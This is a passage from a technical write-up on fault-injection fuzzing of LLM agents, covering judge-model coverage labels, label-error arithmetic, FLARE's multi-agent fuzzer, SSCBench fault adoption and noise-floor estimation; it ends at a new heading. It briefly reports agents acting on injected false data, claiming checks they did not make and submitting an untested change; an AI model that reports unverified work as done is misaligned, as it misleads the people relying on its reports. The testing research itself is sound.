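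The list of categories has to stay fixed during a search. The labelling tool by Gao and colleagues proposes a new category when no existing one fits. This helps a taxonomy grow, but a search could then count "asks for the order number" and "requests the order ID" as two discoveries. An "other" category is safer, as long as it doesn't count as coverage. *CocoaBench* (2026), a benchmark for digital agents, includes one in its list of failures, and its judge assigned that category to fewer than 0.5 per cent of the runs it classified.

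A correct quotation proves only that the passage exists. If the refund agent writes "I have checked the order", quoting it doesn't show that the agent did so. In *Skill Coverage*, Tan, Huang and Sun (2026) tell their judge to ignore such claims and look for evidence such as a tool call, a file or a command's output. A category for something the agent didn't do, such as "never reads the policy", has no passage to quote, so a program should check it in the call log.

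The *CocoaBench* judge returns only category codes, without quotations or reasoning, and is instructed to include a category even if the failure matches it only in part. That may be sensible in a survey of failures, where a missed cause can matter more than an extra one, but in a fault search each extra label can add a useless fault to the corpus.

*CocoaBench* also shortens the trajectory before passing it to the judge, for instance by cutting lists of page elements to 400 characters. This saves tokens, but it can remove the evidence for a category. *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026) shows how much missing evidence can affect the labels. It sorts failed runs into seven types by fixed rules, some of which use flags in the log. Three language models then labelled 150 of these runs without access to the flags. They never assigned two of the types, which the rules had assigned to 45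 runs. For the other five types, when a majority of the models agreed on a label, it matched the rules' label in 77 per cent of runs.

Fault A has the same problem. The refund agent's messages show one call to `issue_refund` and one reply, so a judge can detect the double payment only if its input also includes the changes to the orders database.

### Choosing the list

MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, lists 14 ways in which a system of several agents can fail, grouped into problems in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of the result. Its developers worked from seven agent frameworks and more than 200 tasks, with six expert annotators. A tester can use the list unchanged, but some of the modes don't apply to every agent. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), a study of when agents should consult stronger models, notes that several of them require communication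 between agents. The refund agent works alone, so those cells would stay empty whatever the fault.

Act-ONOMY, the taxonomy by Gao and colleagues, also describes ordinary behaviour. They built it from 565 descriptions of agents in 20 research papers. It has three levels, with 10 actions such as planning and retrieval, 46 sub-actions and 120 leaf categories. The ten actions are too coarse for a search, because a few runs would probably include nearly all of them. In a sample of 32 runs by the coding agent SWE-agent, their tool assigned 2,289 labels, or about 72 per run.

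The leaf categories are more informative. In one of the SWE-agent runs, the agent wrote that it should test its change but couldn't run a server to do so, then submitted the change anyway. Two leaf labels cover this, one for recognising a limit and one for submitting. Gao and colleagues found this combination in four of 16 failed runs and one of 16 successful ones. These numbers are too small to show that the combination leads to failure, but it would make a good coverage category because it also occurs in successful runs.

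A third source of categories is the agent's own instructions. Tan and colleagues use skills, files that tell an agent how to do a certain kind of work. A language model drafts rules from each file, and people correct them. Every rule has the form "When *condition*, the agent shall *behaviour*". For example, when the agent adds calculated values to a spreadsheet, it shall use Excel formulas. A run covers a rule if the condition occurs, whether the agent then obeys the rule or breaks it. The judge records which of the two happened.

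On 87 tasks with 202 skill files, this produced 4,283 different rules. Average coverage of these rules ranged from 38.66 to 45.51 per cent across five combinations of agent and model. Such a list fills up much more slowly than Act-ONOMY's ten actions would, though many of the uncovered rules may concern work that the tasks never require. Successful runs covered about 10 percentage points more than unsuccessful ones, perhaps because the agent got further through the task.

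Rules of this kind suit a fault search because many instructions apply only when something goes wrong. Suppose the refund agent's instructions include "When a lookup fails, try once more before handing the case over". An ordinary refund never covers this rule, but a run with Fault C does. But obeying and breaking the rule fill the same cell, so if the agent tries again in one run and gives up in the next, the second run doesn't count as new. The tester can give each rule two cells, "obeyed" and "broken", though the judge then has to make a harder decision.

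Even this version fails on fault B. The rule might be "When issuing a refund, apply the current policy". The trajectory contains the outdated policy and a £50 refund that matches it, so the judge will record the rule as obeyed unless it also has the current policy. The tester could tell the judge about the injected fault, but the judge might then report an effect in runs where there is none.

### How far judges agree with people

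Several of these studies measured the agreement between two people's labels, and between a judge's labels and a person's. The table gives both as κ, where 1 means full agreement.

| Labels | Two people | Judge and people |
|---|---|---|
| MAST, 14 failure modes | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Act-ONOMY, 10 actions | 0.81 | 0.66–0.79 |
| Act-ONOMY, 46 sub-actions | 0.44 | 0.56–0.64 |
| Act-ONOMY, 120 leaf categories | 0.27 | 0.27–0.33 |
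| Skill rules, covered or not | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| Skill rules, not covered, obeyed or broken | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| *Harbor-Index*, 12 failure modes | 0.66 | 0.51 |

The rows come from different samples, so small differences between them mean little. For the skill rules, the two people agreed about coverage in 98 per cent of 359 cases, and the judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, agreed with them in 88.6 per cent. When the judge also had to decide whether the agent had obeyed the rule, its agreement fell to 81.9 per cent. The Act-ONOMY figures are based on 90 quotations for the two people and 36 for the judges.

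Agreement is highest when the question is narrow and the answer is visible in the trajectory, such as whether the condition in a skill rule occurs. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) supports this on a small scale. Two people sorted 30 mistakes made by judge models into seven causes and agreed on 29, which the study attributes to defining the causes by concrete, observable behaviour. Act-ONOMY's leaf level has 120 categories, some of them similar, and two people agree with each other there no better than a model agrees with a person.

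The last row comes from *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a study of why leading models fail on hard tasks. Two people labelled 200 runs, and a Gemini 3.1 Pro judge then labelled 6,028. Six failure modes had a κ below 0.5, so Shi and colleagues combined them as "Others" in their chart. A fault search should merge or drop such categories before it starts.

A second judge model can't reliably replace the human check, because two judges can easily share a mistake. Gao and colleagues compared Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 523 passages. At the leaf level, the three models agreed with one another far more (κ = 0.65) than any of them agreed with a person. The comparison includes only passages that all three models had picked out, so it leaves out behaviour that any of them overlooked.

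### FLARE's search

*FLARE* (Hui, Li and colleagues, 2026) goes further by using judge labels inside a working fuzzer. It tests systems in which several agents work together, such as a video maker with a script writer, a voice actor, a graphic designer and a director. FLARE mutates the agents rather than their environment, but its use of coverage would also work with environment faults.

Before the search, a language model reads the system's source code, prompts and tool descriptions. From these it builds two lists, which together form the behaviour space:

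- **Intra-agent behaviours** are the separate tasks of each agent. The director, for example, has to produce the video and end the session. FLARE adds three anomalies: an agent produces no valid output for three turns in a row, a conversation continues pointlessly after it should have ended, or an agent drifts away from its assigned job.
- **Inter-agent behaviours** are the valid orders in which the agents can act. If the video maker has a fixed order, there is only one. If the agents choose the order themselves, there are two, because the voice actor and the graphic designer can swap places.

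A test case consists of a user request, the agents' model settings and their starting order. FLARE picks a test case from its corpus and makes one variant. It keeps the request unchanged, because a different request would need a different specification. It may change one agent's sampling temperature, model or both, and it may change the starting order if the system allows it.

After the run, a language model matches the log to the behaviour space. Intra-agent behaviours go into a grid with a row for each agent and a column for each behaviour, and every match fills a cell. FLARE first compares the order of the agents directly with the valid paths. If that fails, it merges consecutive messages from the same agent, folds in nested tool calls, lets independent steps swap places, and tries again. The language model decides these matches too.

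All test cases start with the same weight, which determines how often FLARE selects them. If a variant raises the total coverage of either kind, FLARE adds a fixed amount to the weights of its parent and the mutation that produced it. Otherwise it subtracts a fixed amount. Upper and lower limits prevent any test case from dominating selection or never being selected. Coverage therefore influences the search mainly through the choice of parents. One wrong label has less effect than under AFL's keep rule, since it only shifts a weight by one step.

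Hui and colleagues ran FLARE with GPT-4.1 on 16 open-source applications of 80 to 550 lines each. They compared it with LLM-Fuzzer, which varies the user's request, and with two ordinary Python fuzzers, Frelatage and PythonFuzz.

| | FLARE | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Inter-agent coverage | 96.9% | 87.4% |
| Intra-agent coverage | 91.1% | 90.1% |
| Intra-agent coverage without anomalies | 100% | 100% |
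| Crashes found | 5 | 6 |
| Other failures found | 56 | 0 |

FLARE also covered 94.2 per cent of the statements and 81.7 per cent of the branches, 7.2 and 4.9 percentage points more than the baselines. The 91.1 per cent figure comes from the abstract, but the results for the individual applications average 91.4 per cent.

The paper reports 56 failures specific to multi-agent systems in its abstract, but 61 plus five crashes in its introduction. The detailed results list 25 failures in carrying out tasks, 16 in tool calls, 11 in ending the session and 4 in the order of the agents, which add up to 56. Adding the five crashes gives 61, so the introduction counts the crashes twice.

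Coverage can't explain why FLARE found 56 failures other than crashes and the baselines found none. FLARE's lead in intra-agent coverage is about one point, and it disappears without the anomalies. Unlike the baselines, FLARE has an oracle for these failures. Two language models compare each log with the specification, and the second reviews the findings of the first. In one failure they found, an agent told to analyse property in Rome analysed Milan. A baseline could have caused the same mistake without reporting it, because the program didn't crash. Every tool could detect crashes, and LLM-Fuzzer found one more of them than FLARE. A fair comparison would apply FLARE's oracle to the baselines' logs as well.

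The 9.5-point lead in inter-agent coverage is larger, but much of it comes from one application, a chess simulation in which FLARE covered the valid path and none of the baselines did. Raising one of 16 applications from 0 to 100 per cent adds 6.25 points to the average.

Hui and colleagues also do not report how accurate the coverage labels are. People checked the specifications and found 61 of 64 parts correct, but the study describes no such check of the matches between logs and behaviours. FLARE is good evidence that a fuzzer can use labels from a judge model, but how much the labels helped it find failures is unknown.

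### How label errors add up

Suppose a judge uses 30 categories and wrongly assigns each category to 1 per cent of the runs where it doesn't apply. If the errors are independent, a run where no category applies has a 0.99³⁰, or about 74 per cent, chance of getting no wrong labels, so about 26 per cent of such runs get at least one. The table gives this share for other error rates and numbers of categories.

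| Wrong labels per category | 10 categories | 30 categories | 120 categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 11.3% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 26.0% | 70.1% |
| 5% | 40.1% | 78.5% | 99.8% |

Real errors are unlikely to be independent. If the judge misreads one long message, it may assign three wrong labels, so fewer runs are affected but each has more errors. With 30 categories and a 1 per cent error rate for each, the share of runs with at least one wrong label can be anywhere between 1 and 30 per cent.

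A wrong label counts as new only if its cell is still empty, which limits the number of useless faults in the corpus. But once a wrong label has filled a cell, the search discards later faults that really do produce that behaviour, because it treats the behaviour as already seen. Suppose 20 of the 30 behaviours haven't occurred in the first 100 runs, and the judge has a 1 per cent chance per run of wrongly assigning each one. Each of their cells then has a 63 per cent chance of having been filled by mistake (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), so about 13 are probably full. Pairing categories with fault types creates more cells for both real discoveries and errors to fill.

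Missed labels do less harm when the behaviour occurs in more than one run. If a behaviour occurs in three runs and the judge misses it 30 per cent of the time, the chance of missing it in all three is 2.7 per cent, again assuming independent errors. The judge may never record a behaviour that occurs only once in a search.

A judge can agree closely with people and still have a high rate of wrong positive labels, because most categories are absent from most runs. For example, a behaviour might occur in 10 of 1,000 runs, and the judge might find nine of them but wrongly report the behaviour in 20 others. It would then agree with a human reader in 97.9 per cent of the runs, yet 20 of its 29 positive labels would be wrong. κ would be about 0.45, which reflects these errors better. A tester should therefore count wrong positive labels separately for each category, ideally on runs without faults,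 where categories such as "hands the case over" should almost never apply.

Each task has about 61 skill rules on average, and the judge disagreed with people about coverage in 11.4 per cent of cases, or roughly seven cells per run. Some of these are missed labels, and many of the others concern rules that earlier runs have already covered, but a keep rule that accepted any new cell would still admit many errors at the start.

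Only labels for empty cells matter, so the tester can limit extra checks to those. A second judge can read the quoted passage with some context and confirm or reject the label. If its errors were independent of the first judge's, a 1 per cent error rate would fall to 0.01 per cent. Gao and colleagues' figures suggest that judges share mistakes, so such a large improvement is unlikely. A program is better than a second judge where it can check the label, for instance by looking for a second refund in the database. Repeated runs can also filter out some errors, but not a mistake that the judge makes every time.

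### When the judge changes

The labels in an archive depend on the judge model that assigned them. If the tester switches to another judge during a search, the new one may use a category that the old one hardly ever assigned, and faults that have no new effect then enter the corpus in a burst. The opposite problem is harder to notice. If the old judge assigned a category too freely, that category's cell is already full, and the new judge's more careful labels can't add anything to it.

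*MAESTRO* (2026), an evaluation suite for multi-agent systems, had additional judge models assess the same outputs with the same definitions of failure, and the judges could still disagree about the type of failure. Gao and colleagues found that their three judges ranked the ten actions by frequency in almost the same order (rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.99), so a summary of average behaviour can stay much the same when the judge changes. A coverage archive is much more sensitive to the choice of judge, because one different label is enough to make a run count as new.

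When Hui and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with Gemini 3 Pro in FLARE, intra-agent coverage fell from 91.4 to 81.6 per cent and inter-agent coverage from 96.9 to 90.6, while the number of failures other than crashes rose from 56 to 67. The drop in intra-agent coverage is several times FLARE's lead over the best baseline. Excluding anomalies, the drop is only 1.2 points, so the two models differed mostly in how many anomalies they recorded. Hui and colleagues conclude that coverage hardly depends on the model, but the figures they cite for this appear to be statement and branch coverage. The new model also rebuilt the behaviour space and served as the oracle, so differences in labelling may not account for the whole change.

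A tester can reduce the problem by using one exact model version and the same instructions for the whole search. But commercial models eventually disappear, which Gao and colleagues warn makes older results harder to reproduce. A model with downloadable weights avoids this. It also helps to keep all trajectories, so that a new judge can relabel the archive before the search continues. The tester can also rerun the judge occasionally on a few dozen human-labelled trajectories.

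### Failure labels as coverage

Lists of failure types are easy to find but make a poor coverage signal. *Ask Your Advisor* applies MAST only to failed runs, and *CocoaBench* and Shi and colleagues also use their lists to explain failures. A search that did the same would give every successful run an empty signature, so the signal couldn't help the search reach its first failure.

The tester could also apply the list to successful runs. Some failure modes describe behaviour that an agent can recover from, such as ignoring another agent's message, and these can serve as intermediate steps in the search. Others, such as failing to complete the task, only repeat the oracle's verdict.

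Failure labels also undermine evaluation of the search. A search that keeps every fault with a new failure label will collect many of them, so their number isn't evidence that the guidance works. If the same model also acts as the oracle, one misreading can produce both a new signature and a false report of a failure. FLARE comes close to this, because the only intra-agent cells that separate it from LLM-Fuzzer are anomalies, and one of them, a conversation that continues after it should have ended, is also a failure that its oracle reports.

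Neutral categories avoid most of this. For the refund agent, the list could include "repeats a failed lookup", "asks the customer for missing data", "states an order detail that no tool returned", "remarks that data looks wrong" and "hands the case over". Each can occur in a good run or a bad one, except perhaps the invented detail. After Fault C, these categories distinguish a repeated lookup, a question to the customer and an invented order, which a record of error handlers can't do. The oracle can then check whether the refund was correct using the orders database, without the judge's labels.

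## Separating the effect of a fault from sampling noise

Even if the tester extracted a new signature without error, something other than the fault may have caused it. The agent may have taken a different route by chance, and it may never have encountered the fault. One run is enough to check whether the agent encountered the fault, but ruling out chance usually takes several.

### Whether the fault reached the agent

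A fault acts only if the agent makes the call it targets. If the search mutates Fault A to target the second call to `issue_refund`, the injector does nothing in an ordinary run, which has no second call, and any new signature is due to chance. The injector should log every time it acts, and the search shouldn't keep a fault that never acted. Runs in which the fault stayed inactive can still serve as extra fault-free runs, but they are a biased sample. For example, a fault on the second order lookup stays inactive only when the agent looks up the order once, so these runs exclude the less common routes in which the agent looks it up again.

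A fault can also reach the agent without influencing it, for example if it corrupts a field that the agent doesn't need. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) traces faults from delivery to influence. In its terms, a run triggers the fault if the agent receives the false information. The agent uses the affected fact if a later message or tool call depends on it, whether the agent has that fact right or wrong. The agent adopts the fault if it treats the false information as true.

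They tested 30 cases of each of four faults on the retail and airline tasks of τ-bench. The models were DeepSeek Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model received a faulted case only after it had solved the same task without the fault. The table covers one run per model and case:

| Fault | What it does | Runs that adopted it |
|---|---|---|
| ReturnDate | Moves the return flight to before the outbound one | 149 of 149 |
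| PaySource | Changes the category of a payment method | 89 of 150 |
| ItemOption | Replaces an ordered item's option with another | 47 of 58 |
| WriteEffect | Drops an update but reports success | 101 of 141 |

All but two of the 1,191 faulted runs, counting repeats, triggered the fault. Of the 536 runs in the main analysis, only five never used the affected fact. Rates of triggering and use should be lower in a search, because He et al. chose facts that mattered to the task, while a mutated fault can affect any part of the environment.

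An agent can adopt a fault without having seen any evidence against it. With WriteEffect, the agent can discover the dropped update by reading the reservation again. Of the 101 runs in which the agent adopted this fault, it never saw the unchanged reservation in 57, saw it only after relying on the false report in 27, and saw it beforehand in 17. GPT-5.6 Luna saw the unchanged reservation in time in all 29 of its runs and adopted the fault once. DeepSeek V4 Pro adopted the fault in all 30 of its runs, never having seen the unchanged reservation.

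Tracing false information through a run makes it much easier to tell a fault's effect from chance. If the agent repeats an injected return date in its next message, the date almost certainly came from the fault, so one run is enough to show this. Injected values are easy to find with a text search if they occur nowhere else in the environment. The method doesn't work for timeouts and delays, which insert no value.

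A judge model is a less reliable way to detect adoption. He et al. compared several automatic methods with human labels on 120 faulted runs. A judge that received a description of the fault wrongly reported adoption in 16 of the 20 non-adopting runs for which it gave a verdict, apparently because it recognised the fault without checking whether the agent relied on it. In 51 per cent of cases, the best method identified the exact step where the agent first relied on the fault.

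The same agent can also respond differently to the same fault from one run to the next. He and colleagues repeated cases up to three times with three of the models. In 11 of 89 groups of repeats, the runs within a group differed in whether the contrary evidence arrived before the first use, after it or not at all. Two of the three models ran at temperature zero, the setting meant to minimise random sampling.

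### How much agents vary without a fault

Rerunning a task without a fault measures the noise floor. Two 2026 studies did this on a large scale, though neither was about fault injection.

In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks, producing 1,140 traces. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 70B, all at temperature 1. The simulated tools always returned the same result for the same call, so the variation between runs came from the models.

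Yagubyan measured how similar the order of tools was in each pair of runs. The measure counts the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence into the other, divides by the length of the longer one, and subtracts the result from 1. If the refund agent makes its usual five calls in one run and adds a second policy lookup in another, the similarity is 1 − 1/6 = 0.83. The study's average was 0.87. Final messages matched exactly less than 5 per cent of the time. Argument similarity, the share of name-value pairs that two runs had in common at each step, averaged 0.69. It was lower for vague requests (0.52) than for clear ones (0.72), so the noise floor depends on the task as well as the model.

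When two runs diverged, they first did so in the first two steps in 60 per cent of cases. This is weak evidence about long runs, because even the hard tasks averaged only three tool calls, which left few later steps where runs could diverge.

Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark that requires combining facts from several documents, for a total of 8,000 runs at temperature 0.7. The agent had tools for searching, retrieving a document and giving the answer, and took about four or five steps per run.

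Both studies counted the distinct sequences in ten runs. The first run is always new, so subtracting one and dividing by nine gives the average chance that each of the other runs brought a new sequence:

| Study | Model | Distinct sequences in ten runs | Average chance of a new one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yagubyan | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini | 1.6 | 7% |
| Yagubyan | GPT-4o mini | 1.8 | 9% |
| Yagubyan | Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.2 | 13% |
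| Yagubyan | Llama 3.3 70B | 3.3 | 26% |
| Mehta | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.3 | 14% |
| Mehta | GPT-5 | 2.4 | 16% |
| Mehta | Gemini 3 Pro | 3.2 | 24% |
| Mehta | Llama 3.1 70B | 4.2 | 36% |

These models are no longer current, and longer tasks would probably give higher rates. In Mehta's data, questions that took more steps also produced more distinct sequences, with rank correlations of 0.50 to 0.74. A fault that makes the agent take extra steps may therefore also increase random variation. If so, fault-free reruns would underestimate the random variation in runs with that fault.

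### Consistency and correctness

Both studies also found that agents were right more often on tasks where their runs agreed. Mehta compared questions with at most two distinct sequences with those that had four or more:

| Model | Correct, at most two sequences | Correct, four or more | Gap on easy questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4% | 60.3% | −0.5 points |
| GPT-5 | 85.9% | 53.1% | +6.8 points |
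| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 41.2% | +16.5 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82.3% | 64.7% | +11.2 points |

Difficulty explains much of the gap, since a hard question can make the agent both less consistent and more often wrong. Mehta estimated each question's difficulty from the four models' average accuracy. On easy questions, the gap shrank for every model and disappeared for Claude. After adjusting for difficulty, the correlation between the number of sequences and accuracy was −0.49 for Gemini, −0.16 for GPT-5 and Llama, and 0.01 for Claude. Claude's correlation may be near zero because it answered most questions correctly and consistently.

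Yagubyan found that 90.2 per cent of answers were correct where the order of tools was most consistent and 61.2 per cent where it was least consistent, but did not adjust for difficulty. Part of the link also comes from the scoring, because omitting a required tool makes a run count as incorrect and makes its sequence less similar to the others.

Agents can also be consistently wrong. In Mehta's *Confident and Wrong* (2026), four models attempted 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified five times each. GPT-5 submitted a repair in every run, but on 19 tasks all five repairs failed the tests. The same happened on 33 tasks with Llama 4 Maverick, seven with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The 19 tasks accounted for most of GPT-5's failed runs.

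Mehta argues that the agent misreads the bug the same way each time. The wrong repairs for one task were far more alike than repairs for different tasks. But repairs for one task often change the same file, so they would be more alike even if the agent misread the bug differently each time. Comparing the wrong repairs with correct ones for the same task would have been a better test.

Repeated runs can show that a fault's effect is real, but the oracle is still needed to determine whether the agent failed. A fault that makes the agent fail in the same way every time produces the same signature in every run, while a harmless fault may produce many different ones.

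*Confident and Wrong* also reports that, on long tasks, the average similarity between the command sequences of two runs was only 0.07 to 0.32, depending on the model. A signature made of the whole command sequence would be too fine for such tasks, because nearly every run would produce a new one.

### Estimating the noise floor

The chance of a new signature falls as the archive fills, so an average over the first ten runs overstates it for later ones. The Good–Turing estimate gives the chance for the next run. It is the number of signatures seen exactly once, called singletons, divided by the number of runs:

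*P*(new) ≈ *f*₁ / *n*

Suppose the refund agent completes 20 runs without a fault. Eight runs have the usual signature, two other signatures occur twice each, and eight more occur once each. The estimated chance that another fault-free run would produce a new signature is 8/20, or 40 per cent. This works because each run can be treated as the new one, and eight of the 20 have a signature that none of the other 19 share.

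With so few runs, the estimate has a standard error of about 15 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be 25 or 55 per cent. If a signature consists of small parts, such as pairs of calls, the tester counts the runs that contain at least one part found in no other run.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied this estimate to ordinary fuzzing, using a week-long AFL run on an image library. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had occurred exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next input would find a new path was about 7 in a million. After a day, the estimate had fallen to 8 in 10 million, or one new path every 15 minutes. AFL happened to have found its latest path only 31 seconds earlier, so the time since the last discovery was a poor guide to its progress.

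The Chao1 estimate of the total number of signatures adds a small correction for sample size to the formula that Bhardwaj uses for decision paths:

*S* ≈ *d* + ((*n* − 1)/*n*) × *f*₁² / (2*f*₂)

The 20 refund runs produced 11 distinct signatures (*d*), of which eight occurred once (*f*₁) and two occurred twice (*f*₂). The estimated total is therefore 11 + 0.95 × 64/4, or about 26, which leaves about 15 signatures unseen. If these share the remaining 40 per cent of the probability equally, each has a less than 3 per cent chance of appearing in a given run. Many singletons with few doubles generally mean that the remaining probability is spread over many rare signatures.

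A fuzzer chooses new inputs based on the results of earlier ones, so its runs don't come from the single fixed source that both estimates assume. Böhme's figures imply a total of about 6,370 paths after 12 hours and about 5,200 after a day. By the end of the week, AFL had found 5,392 paths, and the estimated total was 5,408. Compared with that final estimate, the first was too high and the second too low, neither by more than a fifth. Fault-free reruns fit the assumption much better, as long as the tester restores the environment each time and the provider doesn't change the model.

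During a search, the archive also collects signatures from faulted runs, and a hosted model may change, so the noise floor can shift. A simple safeguard is to leave out the fault in every tenth run and record how often those runs produce new signatures. This uses a tenth of the budget and estimates the current noise floor.

### Requiring a repeat

Running each fault several times and keeping it if any run produces a new signature makes false positives more likely. With a noise floor of 40 per cent, a fault with no effect has a 1 − 0.6⁵ = 92 per cent chance of producing at least one new signature in five runs.

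Requiring the same new signature to appear in at least two runs is better. If the 40 per cent is spread over 20 signatures with a 2 per cent chance each, any given signature has a 0.38 per cent chance of appearing at least twice in five runs. Across all 20, the chance of a false keep is about 8 per cent.

The benefit depends on how thinly the noise is spread:

| Unseen signatures sharing the 40% | Chance of each per run | False keeps with two matches in five runs |
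|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10% | 31% |
| 20 | 2% | 8% |
| 40 | 1% | 4% |

Fault-free reruns before the search help most with the common signatures in the top row. A signature that occurs in 10 per cent of ordinary runs has an 88 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 20 such runs. Once it appears, it is in the archive and can't mislead the search. The repeat requirement deals with rarer signatures.

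An agent search can save runs by rerunning only new finds, as AFL++ does. The search runs each fault once. If the signature is new, it runs the fault up to four more times and keeps the fault if that signature recurs. A fault with no effect then takes about 2.6 runs on average at a 40 per cent noise floor. The table compares this rule with the others. Its rows for real effects ignore noise and assume that the fault always produces the same new signature when it has an effect.

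| Effect of the fault | Kept after one new run | Kept with two matches in five runs | Kept if the first run is new and its signature recurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| New signature in 80% of runs | 80% | 99% | 80% |
| New signature in 50% of runs | 50% | 81% | 47% |
| New signature in 20% of runs | 20% | 26% | 12% |
| New signature in 10% of runs | 10% | 8% | 3% |
| No effect | 40% | 8% | 3% |

Rerunning only new finds misses more real effects than always running five times, but the runs it saves can go to other faults.

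A signature must be able to repeat across runs of the same fault. Suppose Fault C makes the refund agent look up the order again in all five runs, but the agent makes its later calls in a different sequence each time. The search would discard the fault if it compared complete sequences, because all five differ, but the pair `find_order` → `find_order` occurs in every run and would pass. The search should therefore check each part of a signature for repeats separately where possible. For the same reason, it needs to remove random identifiers and times from database signatures before comparing them.

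A keep rule based only on the archive also misses faults that make a rare behaviour common. If a hand-over to a person occurred in one of 20 fault-free runs, its signature is already in the archive. If it then occurs in four of five runs with a fault, the fault probably matters, but the rule rejects all four. Comparing the two rates with Fisher's exact test detects the difference: if the fault had no effect, the chance of at least four of the five hand-overs falling in the five faulted runs would be about 0.2 per cent. The tester needs a strict threshold, though, because testing hundreds of faults and signatures will produce some uneven splits by chance.

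### Stopping the reruns early

A sequential test gives a rule for deciding, after each rerun, whether to keep the fault, drop it or run it again. Bhardwaj adapts the best-known sequential test, Wald's sequential probability ratio test, to agents. Wald's test compares how likely the results are under two assumptions.

Suppose a new signature would occur in 2 per cent of reruns if it is noise and in 50 per cent if the fault causes it. The score starts at zero. A rerun with the signature adds ln(0.50/0.02) = 3.22, and one without it adds ln(0.50/0.98) = −0.67. If the tester aims for at most 5 per cent false keeps and 10 per cent missed effects, they keep the fault once the score reaches 2.89 and drop it once the score falls to −2.25.

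If the signature recurs in the first rerun, the score is 3.22 and the test ends. After four reruns without the signature, the score is −2.69 and the test drops the fault. The run in which the search first found the signature doesn't count. That run determined which signature to test, so counting it would raise the score even when the signature had appeared by chance.

Bhardwaj's framework needs far more runs because it tests for smaller differences. Detecting a drop of ten percentage points in an agent's success rate takes about 100 runs with a fixed sample size, and he reports that the sequential test used 78 per cent fewer. He estimates that a complex run on a leading model costs $5 to $15, although his own 7,605 test runs cost $227, or about three cents each. A few reruns are usually enough for a fault search, since it looks for behaviour that goes from almost never occurring to occurring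 half the time.

### Reducing the variation

The tester can also remove some of the noise that arises before the fault. If the fault occurs late in a run, the tester can run the agent once up to that point, save a snapshot of the conversation, scaffold and environment, and start several continuations from it, some with the fault and some without. Any difference between the continuations must then have arisen after the snapshot.

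Continuing runs from a shared snapshot also saves compute. If a run has 40 steps and the fault occurs after step 30, ten complete runs take 400 steps, while ten continuations from a snapshot taken after step 30 take 30 + 10 × 10 = 130 steps.

How much noise a snapshot removes depends on the model. In Mehta's HotpotQA tests, Llama's runs had diverged by the second step on half the questions, compared with 4 to 6 per cent for Claude and GPT-5. A snapshot does not remove variation after the fault, and the result may be specific to one starting point. If the agent read the policy before the snapshot, no continuation can show what happens when the agent forgets to read it. Using several snapshots from different runs reduces this risk. The method also requires a test environment that the tester can restore completely, including retry counters and pending writes, which rules out most live services.

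Setting the temperature to zero is simpler but less dependable. Mehta tried it on 20 questions with five runs each. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro followed the same sequence every time, but GPT-5 still averaged 1.4 distinct sequences and Llama 3.1 70B averaged 2.3. Temperature zero also changes the agent under test, so the search can miss failures that users would encounter at the normal setting.

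Some services don't apply the temperature as expected. Gemini repeated the same sequence in more than 99 per cent of Mehta's runs at temperature 0.7 until Mehta changed a second sampling setting. The tester should therefore measure the noise floor on the same service and with the same settings that the agent will use.

Clearer instructions can also reduce variation. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that agents operating a computer became more reliable when their tasks were clearer, but could still behave inconsistently. However, rewriting the task, like changing the temperature, changes what the search is testing.

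Coarser signatures take no extra runs. Yagubyan's results suggest starting with tool names and adding arguments only in broad groups, since the order of tools was much more stable than the arguments. Coarser signatures can hide differences that matter, but some evidence suggests that even quite coarse measures preserve useful information. In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) tested several measures of agreement between an agent's runs, using five models and four sets of tool-use tasks. They ran each task once at temperature zero and three times at 0.7, and checked how well each measure predicted whether the first run succeeded.

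The two best measures of agreement were typically agreement on the set of actions, ignoring order and repetition, and a judge model's verdict on whether two runs had reached the same outcome. The differences between measures were often uncertain, and predicting success is a different task from recognising a new behaviour.

A practical approach is to compute several signatures, from coarse to fine, from the same 20 fault-free runs and use the finest one with an acceptable noise floor. This requires no additional agent runs, although a judge model would have to read each trajectory.

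### Rare effects

The repeat requirement tends to reject faults that affect the agent only occasionally. In the table of keep rules, a fault that produces a new signature in 10 per cent of runs is no more likely to be kept under either repeat rule than a fault with no effect. Yet a fault that makes the agent pay twice in one run out of ten would be a serious finding.

More reruns alone don't solve this. It takes 38 runs to have a 90 per cent chance of seeing an effect that occurs in 10 per cent of runs at least twice. But in 38 runs, at least one of the 20 noise signatures will almost certainly also occur twice. The tester would have to require more than two matches, which takes even more runs. At two minutes a run, 38 runs already take over an hour on one worker, which is far too long to spend on every fault.

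A waiting list requires fewer runs. When a new signature does not recur, the search saves it with its fault instead of discarding both. If a closely related fault later produces the same signature, the search reruns both faults. This combines evidence from mutations that probably share a cause. The match should come from a related fault because a signature with a 2 per cent chance of appearing in each run will appear repeatedly over several hundred runs, even if no fault causes it.

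The repeat requirement should apply to the coverage signal but not to the oracle. If the orders database shows two refunds after one run, the agent or its scaffold made a real mistake, whether or not the fault caused it. The tester should save that trajectory immediately, then rerun the task with and without the fault to find out how often the mistake occurs in each case.

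## Whether new coverage predicts new failures

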